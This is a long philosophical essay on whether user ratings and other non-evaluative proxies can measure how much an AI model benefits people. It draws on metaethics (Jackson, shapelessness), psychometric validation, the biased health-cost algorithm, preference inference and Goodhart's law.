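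Suikkanen's own objection uses Leibniz's law, the principle that one thing can't both have and lack the same feature. Non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are distinct from natural ones, already say that rightness has features that the long "or" lacks. They say that we can tell that an act is right by reflection alone, once we know the ordinary facts about it. They also say that an act is right because of some of its natural features, such as the help it gave, whereas every natural feature counts equally towards its fitting D1. Finally, they say that rightness by its nature bears on what to do. Jackson can't just assume that they are wrong, because that would be assuming his conclusion, and if he has a separate argument that they are wrong, he no longer needs the long "or".

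Streumer suggested to Suikkanen that these features belong to the *concept* of rightness rather than to the property. Naturalists say the same about water and H2O, but Suikkanen thinks it is a category mistake here, because helping someone can make an act right but can't make it have a concept.

Jackson's side could instead adopt a theory on which a property is just the collection of things that have it in each possible world. Step 6 would then follow, because two properties with the same instances in every possible world would be the same collection. But any random collection, such as a teapot, a glacier and a shoe, would also seem to count as a property, unless the theory had a way to distinguish the collections that are real properties from those that aren't.

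McNaughton and Rawling raise a different objection. Suppose people have a reason to do something exactly when it would increase happiness. Anne could read to Betty, which would please them both and bother no one. McNaughton and Rawling argue that Anne then has a reason to read *because* it would increase happiness, and that if one thing holds because of another, they are distinct. This argument seems to prove too much, since people also say that the liquid in a glass is water because it is H2O, without meaning that it has two properties.

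Jackson was less sure of step 6 than Streumer is. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes him as calling necessary coextension a strong but not conclusive reason to identify the properties. Streumer combines the step with an argument that normative properties can't be descriptive, and concludes that there are no normative properties. If he is right, it isn't true that rape is wrong. Stratton-Lake thinks that anyone who has to choose between the belief that rape is wrong and a contested principle about expressions should give up the principle.

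Stratton-Lake also has an objection that applies even if step 6 is true. Astronomers who learned that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name one planet didn't thereby learn what the planet is like. Similarly, learning that "is right" and the long "or" pick out one property wouldn't tell us what kind of property it is. To find out, we would have to look at many right acts and see whether they are alike in some natural way. So on his view, the question of identity depends on whether there is a pattern.

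### How much of the argument a designer needs

The company can stop at step 5, since a reward only has to sort cases correctly. McNaughton and Rawling believe in irreducible normative facts, and they say this belief is independent of whether there is a pattern. So the company could still hope for a formula if it sided with Moore, and it could give up on finding one even if it sided with Jackson. Jackson allows that the long "or" may be infinite and have no visible pattern, and that "ethical language may be needed in practice" if so.

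The long "or" is useless as a reward. To build it, someone has to go through every possible act and list the right ones, so they must already know which acts are right. The list is also far too long to write. Suppose the company describes each conversation by 20 features that are either present or absent, such as whether the user had a medical complaint, whether the assistant told them to see a doctor, and whether they had savings to fall back on. Each feature doubles the number of possible cases, so 20 features give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. A panel that judged one case a minute for eight hours every day would need almost six years. With 30 features there are 1,073,741,824 cases, and the panel would need more than 6,000 years. Jackson's descriptions would require a far longer list, because they contain every natural feature of the act and of the world around it.

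The panel can't save time by judging a sample unless there is a pattern. Three features give eight cases, and there are 256 ways to sort eight cases into "better off" and "not better off". After the panel has judged seven cases, two of those ways still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. Without an assumption about how the cases are related, the panel can only guess. The same would be true with 20 features after judging 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 cases. But if the company knew that exactly one of the 20 features mattered, six well-chosen cases would be enough to find out which one it was and whether it helped or harmed. Being better off surely depends on more than one feature, but a sample can reveal more complex patterns too if it includes more cases.

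### Shapelessness

Some philosophers think that the things an evaluative word applies to don't share a pattern of this kind. John McDowell wrote in 1981 that there may be no way to group exactly those things together in natural terms, however long a list of them we make. We may need to understand the evaluative word to see why they belong together.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* states the thesis precisely: the cases to which an evaluative word correctly applies aren't unified by any real similarity that we could understand without evaluative words. This is stronger than saying that the pattern isn't part of what the word means, because it implies that even a finished ethical theory would reveal no such pattern. A utilitarian who holds that all and only right acts maximise happiness therefore rejects shapelessness, even if she agrees with Moore that "right" doesn't *mean* "maximises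 happiness".

McNaughton and Rawling illustrate the idea with tin openers. A physicist could describe every tin opener atom by atom. But purpose is not a concept in physics, so physics can't explain why a hand-cranked wheel and a hooked blade belong in the same group. Supervenience allows this, since it doesn't require cases that share a value to be alike in any natural way.

Most of the support for shapelessness comes from examples. Väyrynen quotes one from Simon Kirchin about kindness. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it might be cruel. It might be kind if the adult is worried about her teeth, but sharing might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and there seems to be no end to the facts that could come up. Margaret Little gives another example. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite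 someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing the pain of a spinal tap isn't, and it is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common except that they are cruel.

Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel" and "tactful" thick because they tell us more about what a thing is like than thin concepts such as "good" and "bad" do. Thick concepts look promising to a designer because "tactful" might split into a natural description, T, and a thin evaluation, so an act is tactful if it is T and is good because it is T. The designer could then reward T. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that people who deny that thick concepts split up in this way are committed to shapelessness. Her examples make shapelessness easy to believe. A person can show tact by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to herself. Interrupting is usually rude,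 but it can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder.

Roberts also shows that separating a concept's evaluation from its description needn't help the designer. Someone could analyse "tactful" as "good because of some features to do with other people's feelings" and add that those features share no natural pattern. This analysis would leave most of the description blank.

On Roberts's account, if tact is shapeless, two acts could share all their own natural features and still differ in tact because of something in their surroundings. To rule this out, she says, we would have to count the whole world among the features of the act. A designer would then have to record far more than the company's transcripts contain. The same sentence from the assistant about writing to a brother might be kind to one user and hurtful to another because of something that happened at a funeral ten years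 ago.

None of this proves that evaluative words are shapeless. McDowell argued only that supervenience leaves the possibility open, and Roberts says neither side has a knockdown argument. The examples show that short descriptions fail. A longer one that mentioned the child's teeth, her feelings and the adult's reasons might do better, and nobody has shown that longer descriptions must always fail.

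### Can people learn a word that has no pattern behind it?

Jackson thinks they can't. He made the case with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), starting from how natural facts guide moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. We change our minds when we hear that she broke it to save a life, then return to our first view when we hear that many more people died as a result.

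*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) reconstructs an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith about how people learn words. People have finite minds and learn a word like "game" from a limited number of examples, but after enough of them they can usually say whether a new activity is a game. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, the best explanation is that people have latched on to something games have in common, even if it is a complicated disjunction that nobody can put into words. They say the same of "right" and "wrong". If right acts had no pattern in their natural properties, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

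One of several replies Tsu collects is that the explanation is incomplete. If the common pattern is short, it is odd that nobody has stated it even for "game". If it is enormously complex, Jackson and his colleagues need to explain how anyone learns it.

A second reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than check for a feature that all birds share. A third reply appeals to rules of thumb that allow exceptions. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Not all birds fly, but people who know the rule and its exceptions still use the word "bird" well.

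McDowell offers a fourth reply, that people can use a word in the same way because they share a way of life. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his elderly parents. A Chinese observer would see this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch it several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not know why it was pious.

These replies weaken the conclusion that all right acts must share a natural feature. They do less to weaken the idea that a machine could learn moral words, because engineers can compute both similarity to typical examples and rules with exceptions. A machine that relied on either would do well on ordinary cases and worse on strange ones, much as people are slower to classify penguins as birds. The company would then have a useful approximation rather than a condition that held in every case.

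Tsu also points out that people use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Both have the property of being jadeite-or-nephrite, but he calls this a trivial sort of pattern that nobody wanted to deny. He may be right if the question is whether jade is a real kind, but a dealer with a test for each mineral could still sort every stone. For a designer, the trouble with Jackson's "or" is its length, and one with only two parts would be usable.

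Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with value. He notes that "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms, and thinks the same may be true of "painful" and of some terms that biologists use for the structure of organisms. If many ordinary words are like this, the fact that "cruel" can't be defined without using "cruel" shows little about value in particular. Software is good at recognising horses in photographs, though nobody gave it a definition of a horse. So even if we can't define "cruel" in natural terms, a machine might still learn to recognise cruelty.

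### Chang's claim about proxies

*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) reports a talk that the philosopher Ruth Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025. Chang thinks AI designers have made a deep mistake by assuming that they can always achieve an evaluative end by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. For example, a company that wants the best person for a job may have an algorithm look for CVs that resemble those of its current staff. The algorithm may then mark down good applicants whose CVs look different. Chang holds that such proxies will *necessarily* fail, and that designers should mostly avoid them.

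The hiring example shows only that one crude proxy fails. It fails because the current staff are an unrepresentative group, and resembling them is different from being good at the job. The company could instead use work samples, or compare applicants with people who did the job well elsewhere. These proxies will have faults too, but finding faults in several proxies doesn't prove that every possible one is faulty.

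Cheng writes that Chang had reasons from the theory of value, but doesn't set them out. The obvious guess is shapelessness. If no natural pattern unites the best candidates for jobs, no proxy in natural terms could pick out all of them and nobody else. But Chang's claim is about achieving an end across a wide range of circumstances, and a proxy can do that without being right in every possible case. Roberts allows that even a shapeless concept can have a rough natural description. For example, "shows concern for other people's feelings" may pick out most of the tactful acts anyone will ever encounter. Chang's conclusion follows from shapelessness only if the exceptions are also common or serious in the circumstances where people will use the proxy.

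Jackson's argument is a problem for the strongest form of the claim. If supervenience holds, some non-evaluative condition, the long "or", accompanies the value in every circumstance. Chang would have to say that no condition short enough for anyone to use does so. That may well be true of "being better off", but whether it is true, and how badly the best usable condition would do, depends on the value and the range of cases.

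Her claim is more plausible as a warning that a proxy that works for a narrow range of conversations may not work for a wider one. A hospital could judge advice about rashes by whether users with dangerous rashes saw a doctor. This proxy is non-evaluative and fairly good, but the hospital couldn't use it to judge advice on job offers. The wider the range of conversations, the more features matter and the more often one feature changes the significance of another.

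### What a trained classifier learns

The best-known attempt to have a machine learn moral words from examples is Delphi, a language model. A team led from the Allen Institute for AI trained it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations and published its account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Delphi classified helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. People agreed with roughly nine in ten of its answers about situations outside its training examples. The team also found that Delphi had biases and was sometimes inconsistent.

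This is decent evidence that people's moral judgements have a pattern that a machine can learn well enough to handle many new cases. It would surprise someone who thought that only a person who shares our concerns could predict how we use moral words. But it doesn't refute shapelessness. The thesis is about descriptions in natural terms, and Delphi's input was ordinary English, which often already contains some evaluation, as when a piece of news is called "fake". Delphi was also trained on a great deal of human writing before it was trained on moral judgements, so it was hardly independent of the practice. And agreement in nine out of ten cases falls well short of a condition that holds in every case, especially when the new situations resemble the old ones.

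A harder test would use situations described without evaluative words and unlike any in the training examples. If the machine's judgments still matched those of careful human judges, that would count against shapelessness. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the machine might have been trained on too few examples or the wrong ones.

Even perfect agreement would not show that Delphi had identified what is wrong, because its score measures how well it predicts what people *call* wrong, and people can be mistaken. Väyrynen makes the same point about the philosophical debate, which tends to shift from the cases where a word correctly applies to the cases where competent speakers apply it. The argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith is open to this worry, because the fact that people learn to use "right" in similar ways shows at most that there is a pattern in their use of it. If everyone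 in a society learned from the same examples to call a harmless custom wrong, a machine could learn the pattern in their use, but that pattern would include the mistake.

Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions about whether users were better off and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A classifier that agrees with the panel in 92 of those cases could be right in as few as 82, if all 8 disagreements are in cases the panel got right, or as many as 98, if all 8 are in cases the panel got wrong.

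The case of the woman with the rash shows that the one-week rating does not always accompany the value. The company could do better by giving its panel a fuller description of each case, including the user's health and finances some months later, and training a classifier on the panel's verdicts. If the panel included a doctor, the classifier would probably learn to mark down reassurance about a rash that nobody had examined. It might well do this in thousands of conversations that the panel never saw. But it would go wrong in some unusual conversations, and nobody could list them in advance. Because the classifier would be trained to match the panel, the company would also still need to find out how often the panel is right.

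## Third test: how good is the measure as evidence when the value cannot be observed?

The company can't check how often its panel is right by comparing the panel's verdicts with how much better off users really are, because nobody has a record of that. The one-week rating has the same problem, and psychologists have dealt with a version of it for decades.

### Two ways to check a measure

The simplest way to check a measure is to compare it with the quantity itself, or with a much better measure of it. A shopkeeper can put a certified one-kilogram weight on the scales. A hospital can compare a quick test for an infection with a slow laboratory culture and count how often the quick one is wrong. Psychologists call this criterion validity.

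For things like anxiety that can't be observed directly, psychologists rely on construct validity, an idea Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in a 1955 paper. A psychologist starts with a rough theory of anxiety and works out how scores on a good questionnaire should behave. They should agree with older questionnaires and with reports from people's friends, rise before exams, fall after successful treatment, and have little to do with vocabulary size. If enough of these predictions come true, she concludes that the questionnaire probably measures anxiety. If one fails, she has to decide whether the questionnaire or the theory is at fault.

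The company can't directly check its rating against whether someone is better off. It can observe that the woman's rash was the first sign of an illness and that she lost three months of work. Saying that this made her worse off is a further judgement, but hardly anyone would dispute it, so in cases like hers the company can treat the judgement as if it were an observation. It can't do so for the man whom the assistant talked out of writing to his brother, because two sensible people could know everything that happened to him and still disagree about whether he is better off.

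Temperature, like value, can't be observed directly, so nobody could check the first thermometers against the true temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with each other instead. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers filled at different pressures agreed closely, so he trusted the air thermometers. Agreement between measures can therefore be good evidence, but measures can also agree for reasons other than accuracy.

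Suppose the company adds a telephone interview to its rating and finds that the two correlate at 0.5. Each score might reflect three independent things: how much the user benefited, an error common to both measures (such as the effect of the user's general cheerfulness), and an error of its own. The correlation between the two measures is then the share of the variation due to benefit plus the share due to the common error. The correlation of either measure with benefit is the square root of the benefit share alone.

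| Share of variation from benefit | Share from common error | Share from own error | Correlation between the measures | Correlation of each with benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

The company would see the same 0.5 in every row, and surveying more users would only make that figure more precise. To tell the rows apart, it needs a measure that is unlikely to share the same error, such as a medical record instead of another question about how the user feels.

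### Well-being scales

Ed Diener and colleagues published one of the most widely used well-being scales, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in 1985. People rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Psychologists trust the scale mainly because of construct validation. Its scores agree with other questionnaires and with reports from friends and family, and they are fairly stable but can change after events such as losing a job.

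The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron criticised this practice in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They accept its logic in principle, because weighing all the evidence about a thing is a reasonable way to decide whether a scale measures it. But they argue that well-being researchers use a narrow range of evidence, mostly about how questionnaires perform, and disregard philosophical arguments about what well-being is. They call the practice "theory avoidant".

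Suppose a woman has spent twenty years caring for a relative and has stopped hoping for anything else. She scores 30 out of 35, and her friends agree that she is content. If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, she is doing well. If it also requires friendship, education and some control over one's days, she may be doing badly. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes Amartya Sen's related worry that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. The agreement between her score and her friends' reports cannot settle which view of her life is right, because both theories predict it.

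A psychometrician can reasonably reply that the scale measures satisfaction with life, and that researchers can report what raises satisfaction without claiming that it is all there is to well-being. Besides, the rival theories agree about most lives. For example, severe depression is bad for people on all of them, so a scale that detects it is useful whichever theory is true.

I think the reply works as long as people keep to it. Once psychologists say that a therapy makes people better off, they need a further premise, as the welfare economists did, or must at least know that the rival theories agree about these patients. The theories disagree about the carer. Alexandrova calls claims that a therapy makes people better off "mixed claims". Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* defines these as empirical claims about causes or statistics in which the definition of at least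 one variable presupposes a value judgement. "The new version of the assistant leaves users better off" is also a mixed claim.

Dung's example is helpfulness. Some people might think that users often underrate the helpfulness of long, nuanced answers because these take time and concentration to read. On that view, a developer who trains a system on users' ratings may find it harder to make the system helpful than they would expect from the ratings. Someone who thinks that helpfulness is whatever users find helpful would see no problem in the same data.

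### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, 2019), examined one widely used program. It reached 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study. The program was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Cost seems a sensible stand-in because sick people usually cost more.

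The software predicted costs accurately, but this did not stop it from underestimating how sick some patients were. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions and are equally ill. One lives near a clinic and can take time off work, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other often misses appointments because his employer won't give him time off, and his care costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicted both figures to the dollar would rank her above him. Something like this happened on a large scale because Black patients had less access to care than White patients, so their care cost less when they were equally sick.

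Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing Black and White patients who had the same risk score. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, these patients would have been about equally sick. The researchers checked signs of illness in the patients' records, including the number of active chronic conditions, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

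Nobody could have found this by checking the software's predictions against actual costs. The researchers needed a second measure, and the one they used, recorded chronic conditions, is also only a proxy for need. A chronic condition usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor have fewer conditions on record. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, this flaw strengthens the finding, because the records understated how sick they were and the true gap was wider than the measured one.

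The comparison also rests on a normative premise, stated in the SCAN Health Plan slides, that patients with the same score should have the same needs, whatever the colour of their skin. Few people would reject that premise, but it doesn't define need. If need means how much a patient would benefit from the programme, a patient with six conditions that the programme can't improve might need a place less than a patient with two that it can. The figure of 46.5% is a good estimate if need means how ill people are. It could be higher or lower under another definition, and counting illnesses can't settle which definition to use.

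### What behaviour leaves open

Instead of using questionnaires and records, the company could try to infer people's preferences from their choices. Economists call these revealed preferences. Li lists several reasons why choices can mislead, including that people's surroundings constrain them and that they may be trading one value for another. In one pair of experiments Li cites, about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't accommodate.

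These are practical difficulties, and a patient observer might overcome them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a deeper one would remain even if the observer knew everything the person would ever do. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from how they behave. Their model has three parts:

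- A policy, π, gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

The observer sees only the agent's policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

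The most striking case comes from reversing everything. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then give −p the opposite of the original reward:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose a man with a toothache could ring the dentist each evening but always watches television. Television may be worth 1 to him and ringing the dentist 0, and he may be a perfect maximiser, who always picks the option with the higher value. Or television may be worth −1 and ringing the dentist 0, and he may be a perfect minimiser, who always picks the lower. His behaviour would be the same in both cases, but an assistant trying to help him should make it easier for him to watch television in the first case and harder in the second.

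When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs, including the perfect maximiser and the perfect minimiser, need almost no code beyond the policy itself. The believable story, in which the man wants his tooth fixed but keeps putting it off because he is afraid of dentists, takes more code. Part of this argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the believable story could be the shortest.

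An observer who guesses wrong could also do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer chooses to do, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and by which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The reversal proves that behaviour doesn't determine values *by itself*, but nobody interprets people without assumptions. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of anyone unless we take them to be largely rational, and on his view the perfect minimiser isn't a serious possibility. Even with that assumption, we can't tell whether the man is a procrastinator or loves television, which is the question that matters in practice. We could ask him, but his answer would be more behaviour, and to use it we would have to assume that he is honest and knows his own mind, which is usually a fair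 assumption about a man with a toothache.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the task hopeless, because people judge each other to be irrational all the time and often agree. They argue that people must therefore share some of the necessary assumptions, which a designer could build in. They call these assumptions normative because no observation could establish them. A designer who did this well would know what the man wants, but would still have to ask whether getting it is good for him.

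### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's remark that no set of facts implies what ought to be. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, turns Hume's remark into an argument about training data in general:

1. No purely factual premises entail a normative conclusion.
2. The data that developers train on are factual. They record which answer a person preferred, how a person behaved, or whether an output matched an instruction.
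3. So the data can't settle what a system ought to value.

Spizzirri illustrates this with someone who prefers answer A to answer B. They may be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the question, or trying to influence the AI's later behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri holds that no amount of further behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity.

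Spizzirri argues that assuming a normative premise and using the data for the rest only moves the gap. Suppose we assume that a person has a utility function, a single scale on which everything they value has a number, and that the system should serve it. The data then only have to supply the numbers, but the assumption is itself a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". Drawing on Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri also thinks the assumption is false, because values such as liberty and equality have no common measure and so no single scale could represent them.

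The argument proves less than it may seem to, because entailment is a very high standard. Medical records don't entail that a drug will work on the next patient, but they can be excellent evidence that it will. Much of the ambiguity in the example is also about ordinary psychology, and more data would help resolve it. A whim tends to be gone by next week, and a person who misunderstood the question will choose differently once someone explains it.

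More data can't establish the link between what people choose and what is good. Spizzirri is right about that, whether or not goodness is a natural property. But having to assume such a link is not a problem specific to AI developers. A doctor who treats pneumonia assumes that it is better to breathe freely. A chest X-ray can't establish that assumption, but this is no reason to withhold antibiotics. The complaint that the gap has only moved is therefore correct but fairly harmless, because what matters is whether the premise is true.

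Berlin's point is a stronger objection, but only to one premise. If he is right, the company shouldn't assume that everything its users value fits on one scale. It could still assume that a user who loses her savings to bad advice is worse off, other things being equal, and then use data to find out which advice causes such losses.

Spizzirri also considers people who believe in objective moral facts and hope that rich enough data would track them. Spizzirri replies that they would still have to say which moral theory is correct, and how anyone could tell whether a system had tracked the facts or only the biases in a sample of human behaviour. I think this is the strongest part of Spizzirri's argument, and it doesn't depend on Hume. It is the problem of validation again, which gets worse the more controversial the premise is.

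Stating the premise would at least let others judge it. Some philosophers of science recommend that researchers present their results as conditional on stated values. Dung observes that alignment researchers mostly don't do this. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies that Dung discusses describes any of the study's assumptions as ethical or normative. One influential paper on training with human feedback left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined so that the crowdworkers who compared the answers could judge for themselves.

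### Approval as evidence of moral quality

Several research teams have relied entirely on raters to measure moral quality. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. According to The Psychologist, the raters tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. The human answers came from undergraduates, so this wasn't a very hard test.

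Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test, comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, an article in The Decoder, reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The model also used more moral language and more positive language, which may partly explain its higher ratings.

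*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4 came out. The researchers gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. The raters in their pilot study were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. They rated the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful on a 7-point scale. When they had to choose between the two, they chose the model's 57% of the time. The online group chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, but only the online group's preference was statistically significant.

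A larger experiment, with 642 people, gives more evidence about approval as a measure. In 27.4% of cases, people who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather have advice from an AI. People who read both pieces of advice chose the AI's 46.8% of the time when they knew who had written each, and 53.7% of the time when the labels were missing. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is weak evidence, because the question changed from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is clearer, because people read the same advice with and without them. They approved of the AI's advice about seven percentage points less often when they knew that a machine had written it. Since the advice was the same, approval can't have been measuring only its quality.

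The raters may also have been responding to the writing. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the substance of the advice from its delivery. Terwiesch says in *Scientific American*'s *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone with the skill to persuade can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good. A published reply to Aharoni's team makes a similar claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Asking more raters wouldn't solve this. If smooth prose adds 0.3 points to everyone's rating, the average of 900 ratings will be precise but still 0.3 points too high. A better test would have an editor rewrite Appiah's advice in the model's style, and the model's in his, to see whether the ratings followed the style or the advice.

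The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in the same article that Appiah may think hard about an answer that a hurried rater finds difficult to accept. He thought it wrongheaded to assume that the average opinion of crowdworkers is more reliable than Appiah's. That is fair, but Appiah's opinion isn't the moral truth either, and someone who doubts the crowd has to find another standard. The paper *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes one attempt, an early system called MedEthEx that learned from a professional medical ethicist. She rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and said which response was right. The system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed with each other, as medical ethicists do.

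These studies are good evidence that people like a language model's moral advice about as much as a respected columnist's, but weaker evidence that the advice is as good. Approval surely has some connection with quality, since most people would give a low rating to advice to steal from a grandmother. The connection is probably weakest for the dilemmas in The Ethicist, which readers send in because the answer isn't obvious.

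### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that there can't be a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They consider a benchmark that scores a system by how closely it agrees with the average player. They object that this would measure agreement with the opinions of a particular group of people, and would treat what people say they would do as if it were what a car ought to do. They add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out tensions between theories and intuitions. Philippa Foot, for example, introduced the trolley problem to think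 about abortion. They think it is a category mistake to mark a system right or wrong on such a case, because the case is designed to have no right answer.

This argument is persuasive about trolley problems, but most moral questions aren't dilemmas. An assistant shouldn't help a man find the new address of a former girlfriend who has a restraining order against him, and a benchmark could include a thousand requests like that. The benchmark would still miss part of what we want from a good adviser, such as noticing a moral problem that nobody has pointed out.

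LaCroix and Luccioni give two arguments that would also apply to these cases. The first is that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has one. The second is that even if moral realists are right that it does, a system in use will meet situations that its training data didn't include, and rare mistakes can be serious when people's lives are involved.

Neither argument shows that benchmarks are impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni say only that researchers can't take moral realism for granted, not that it is false. An unproven assumption leaves a score open to question, but it doesn't make the score meaningless. Not every test needs objective moral facts behind it, either. People made the rules of tax law, and examiners can still mark a tax exam. Rare situations are a problem for every benchmark, including those for reading X-rays, because they limit what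 we can infer from a good score about unusual cases.

The arguments do count heavily against a single score for "how ethical" a system is. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead, and say which values they mean and whose they are. A benchmark could follow that advice by reporting, for example, that "the system refused 97% of these requests to locate someone who was hiding from the person asking." Others can check this claim and dispute the rule behind it. The claim also has the conditional form that Dung found missing from alignment papers.

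### Checking the one-week rating

The company should copy the method of the health-cost study and look for measures that go wrong for different reasons than its rating does. For users with rashes, it could ask permission to see their medical records six months later. If 4% of the users who gave a 5 turned out to have a serious condition that had gone untreated, and so did 4% of those who gave a 2, the rating would be no evidence about the harm that matters most in these conversations. For letters to estranged relatives, it could interview users after a year and ask whether they were glad of what they had sent. If those who had given a 5 were glad much more often, that would support the rating, though less than it seems to, because a cheerful person may be generous both times. In each case the company would also have to state its assumptions, for instance that untreated illness is bad for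 people, or that a person's view of a letter a year later is a good guide to whether it was worth sending.

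## Fourth test: what happens when options are selected by a noisy measure?

The company could use medical records and later interviews to learn how well the rating tracks benefit across the conversations its assistant already has. But it plans to use the rating to choose between replies and between versions. The highest-rated options aren't typical, so a measure that is good evidence about most options can be poor evidence about the one it selects.

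### Four ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which aiming at a proxy can break its link with a goal. The simplest, which they call regressional, is unavoidable with an inexact measure. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, an option with a high score probably has both a high value and lucky noise. Suppose the company tries out twenty versions of the assistant for a week each. The version with the best average rating is probably better than most, but it probably also benefited from luck, such as an unusually cheerful set of users, so its rating will tend to fall when the company measures it again.

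Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to unusual conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Sometimes the old relationship was only an approximation. Reassuring replies may go with better outcomes when replies range from curt to kind, but an assistant that reassures everyone will also reassure people who ought to be alarmed. In other cases the relationship changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The rating has a similar limit because it stops at 5, so a user whom the assistant saved from ruin can't rate it higher than a user who gave it a 5 for improving a letter.

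Both of these can happen when the company only selects from existing options, but causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Benefit normally affects the rating partly through the user's mood, so the company could raise ratings by sending everyone a voucher an hour before the survey, without making the advice any more helpful. More crudely, an engineer could break the link between benefit and ratings by changing the survey's default answer from 3 to 5. An intervention can also benefit users and still make ratings a worse measure of benefit. If clear writing makes users like a reply more and also helps them act on it, the company should make every reply clear. But once it has done so, the remaining differences between ratings come from other things and may be poor evidence of benefit.

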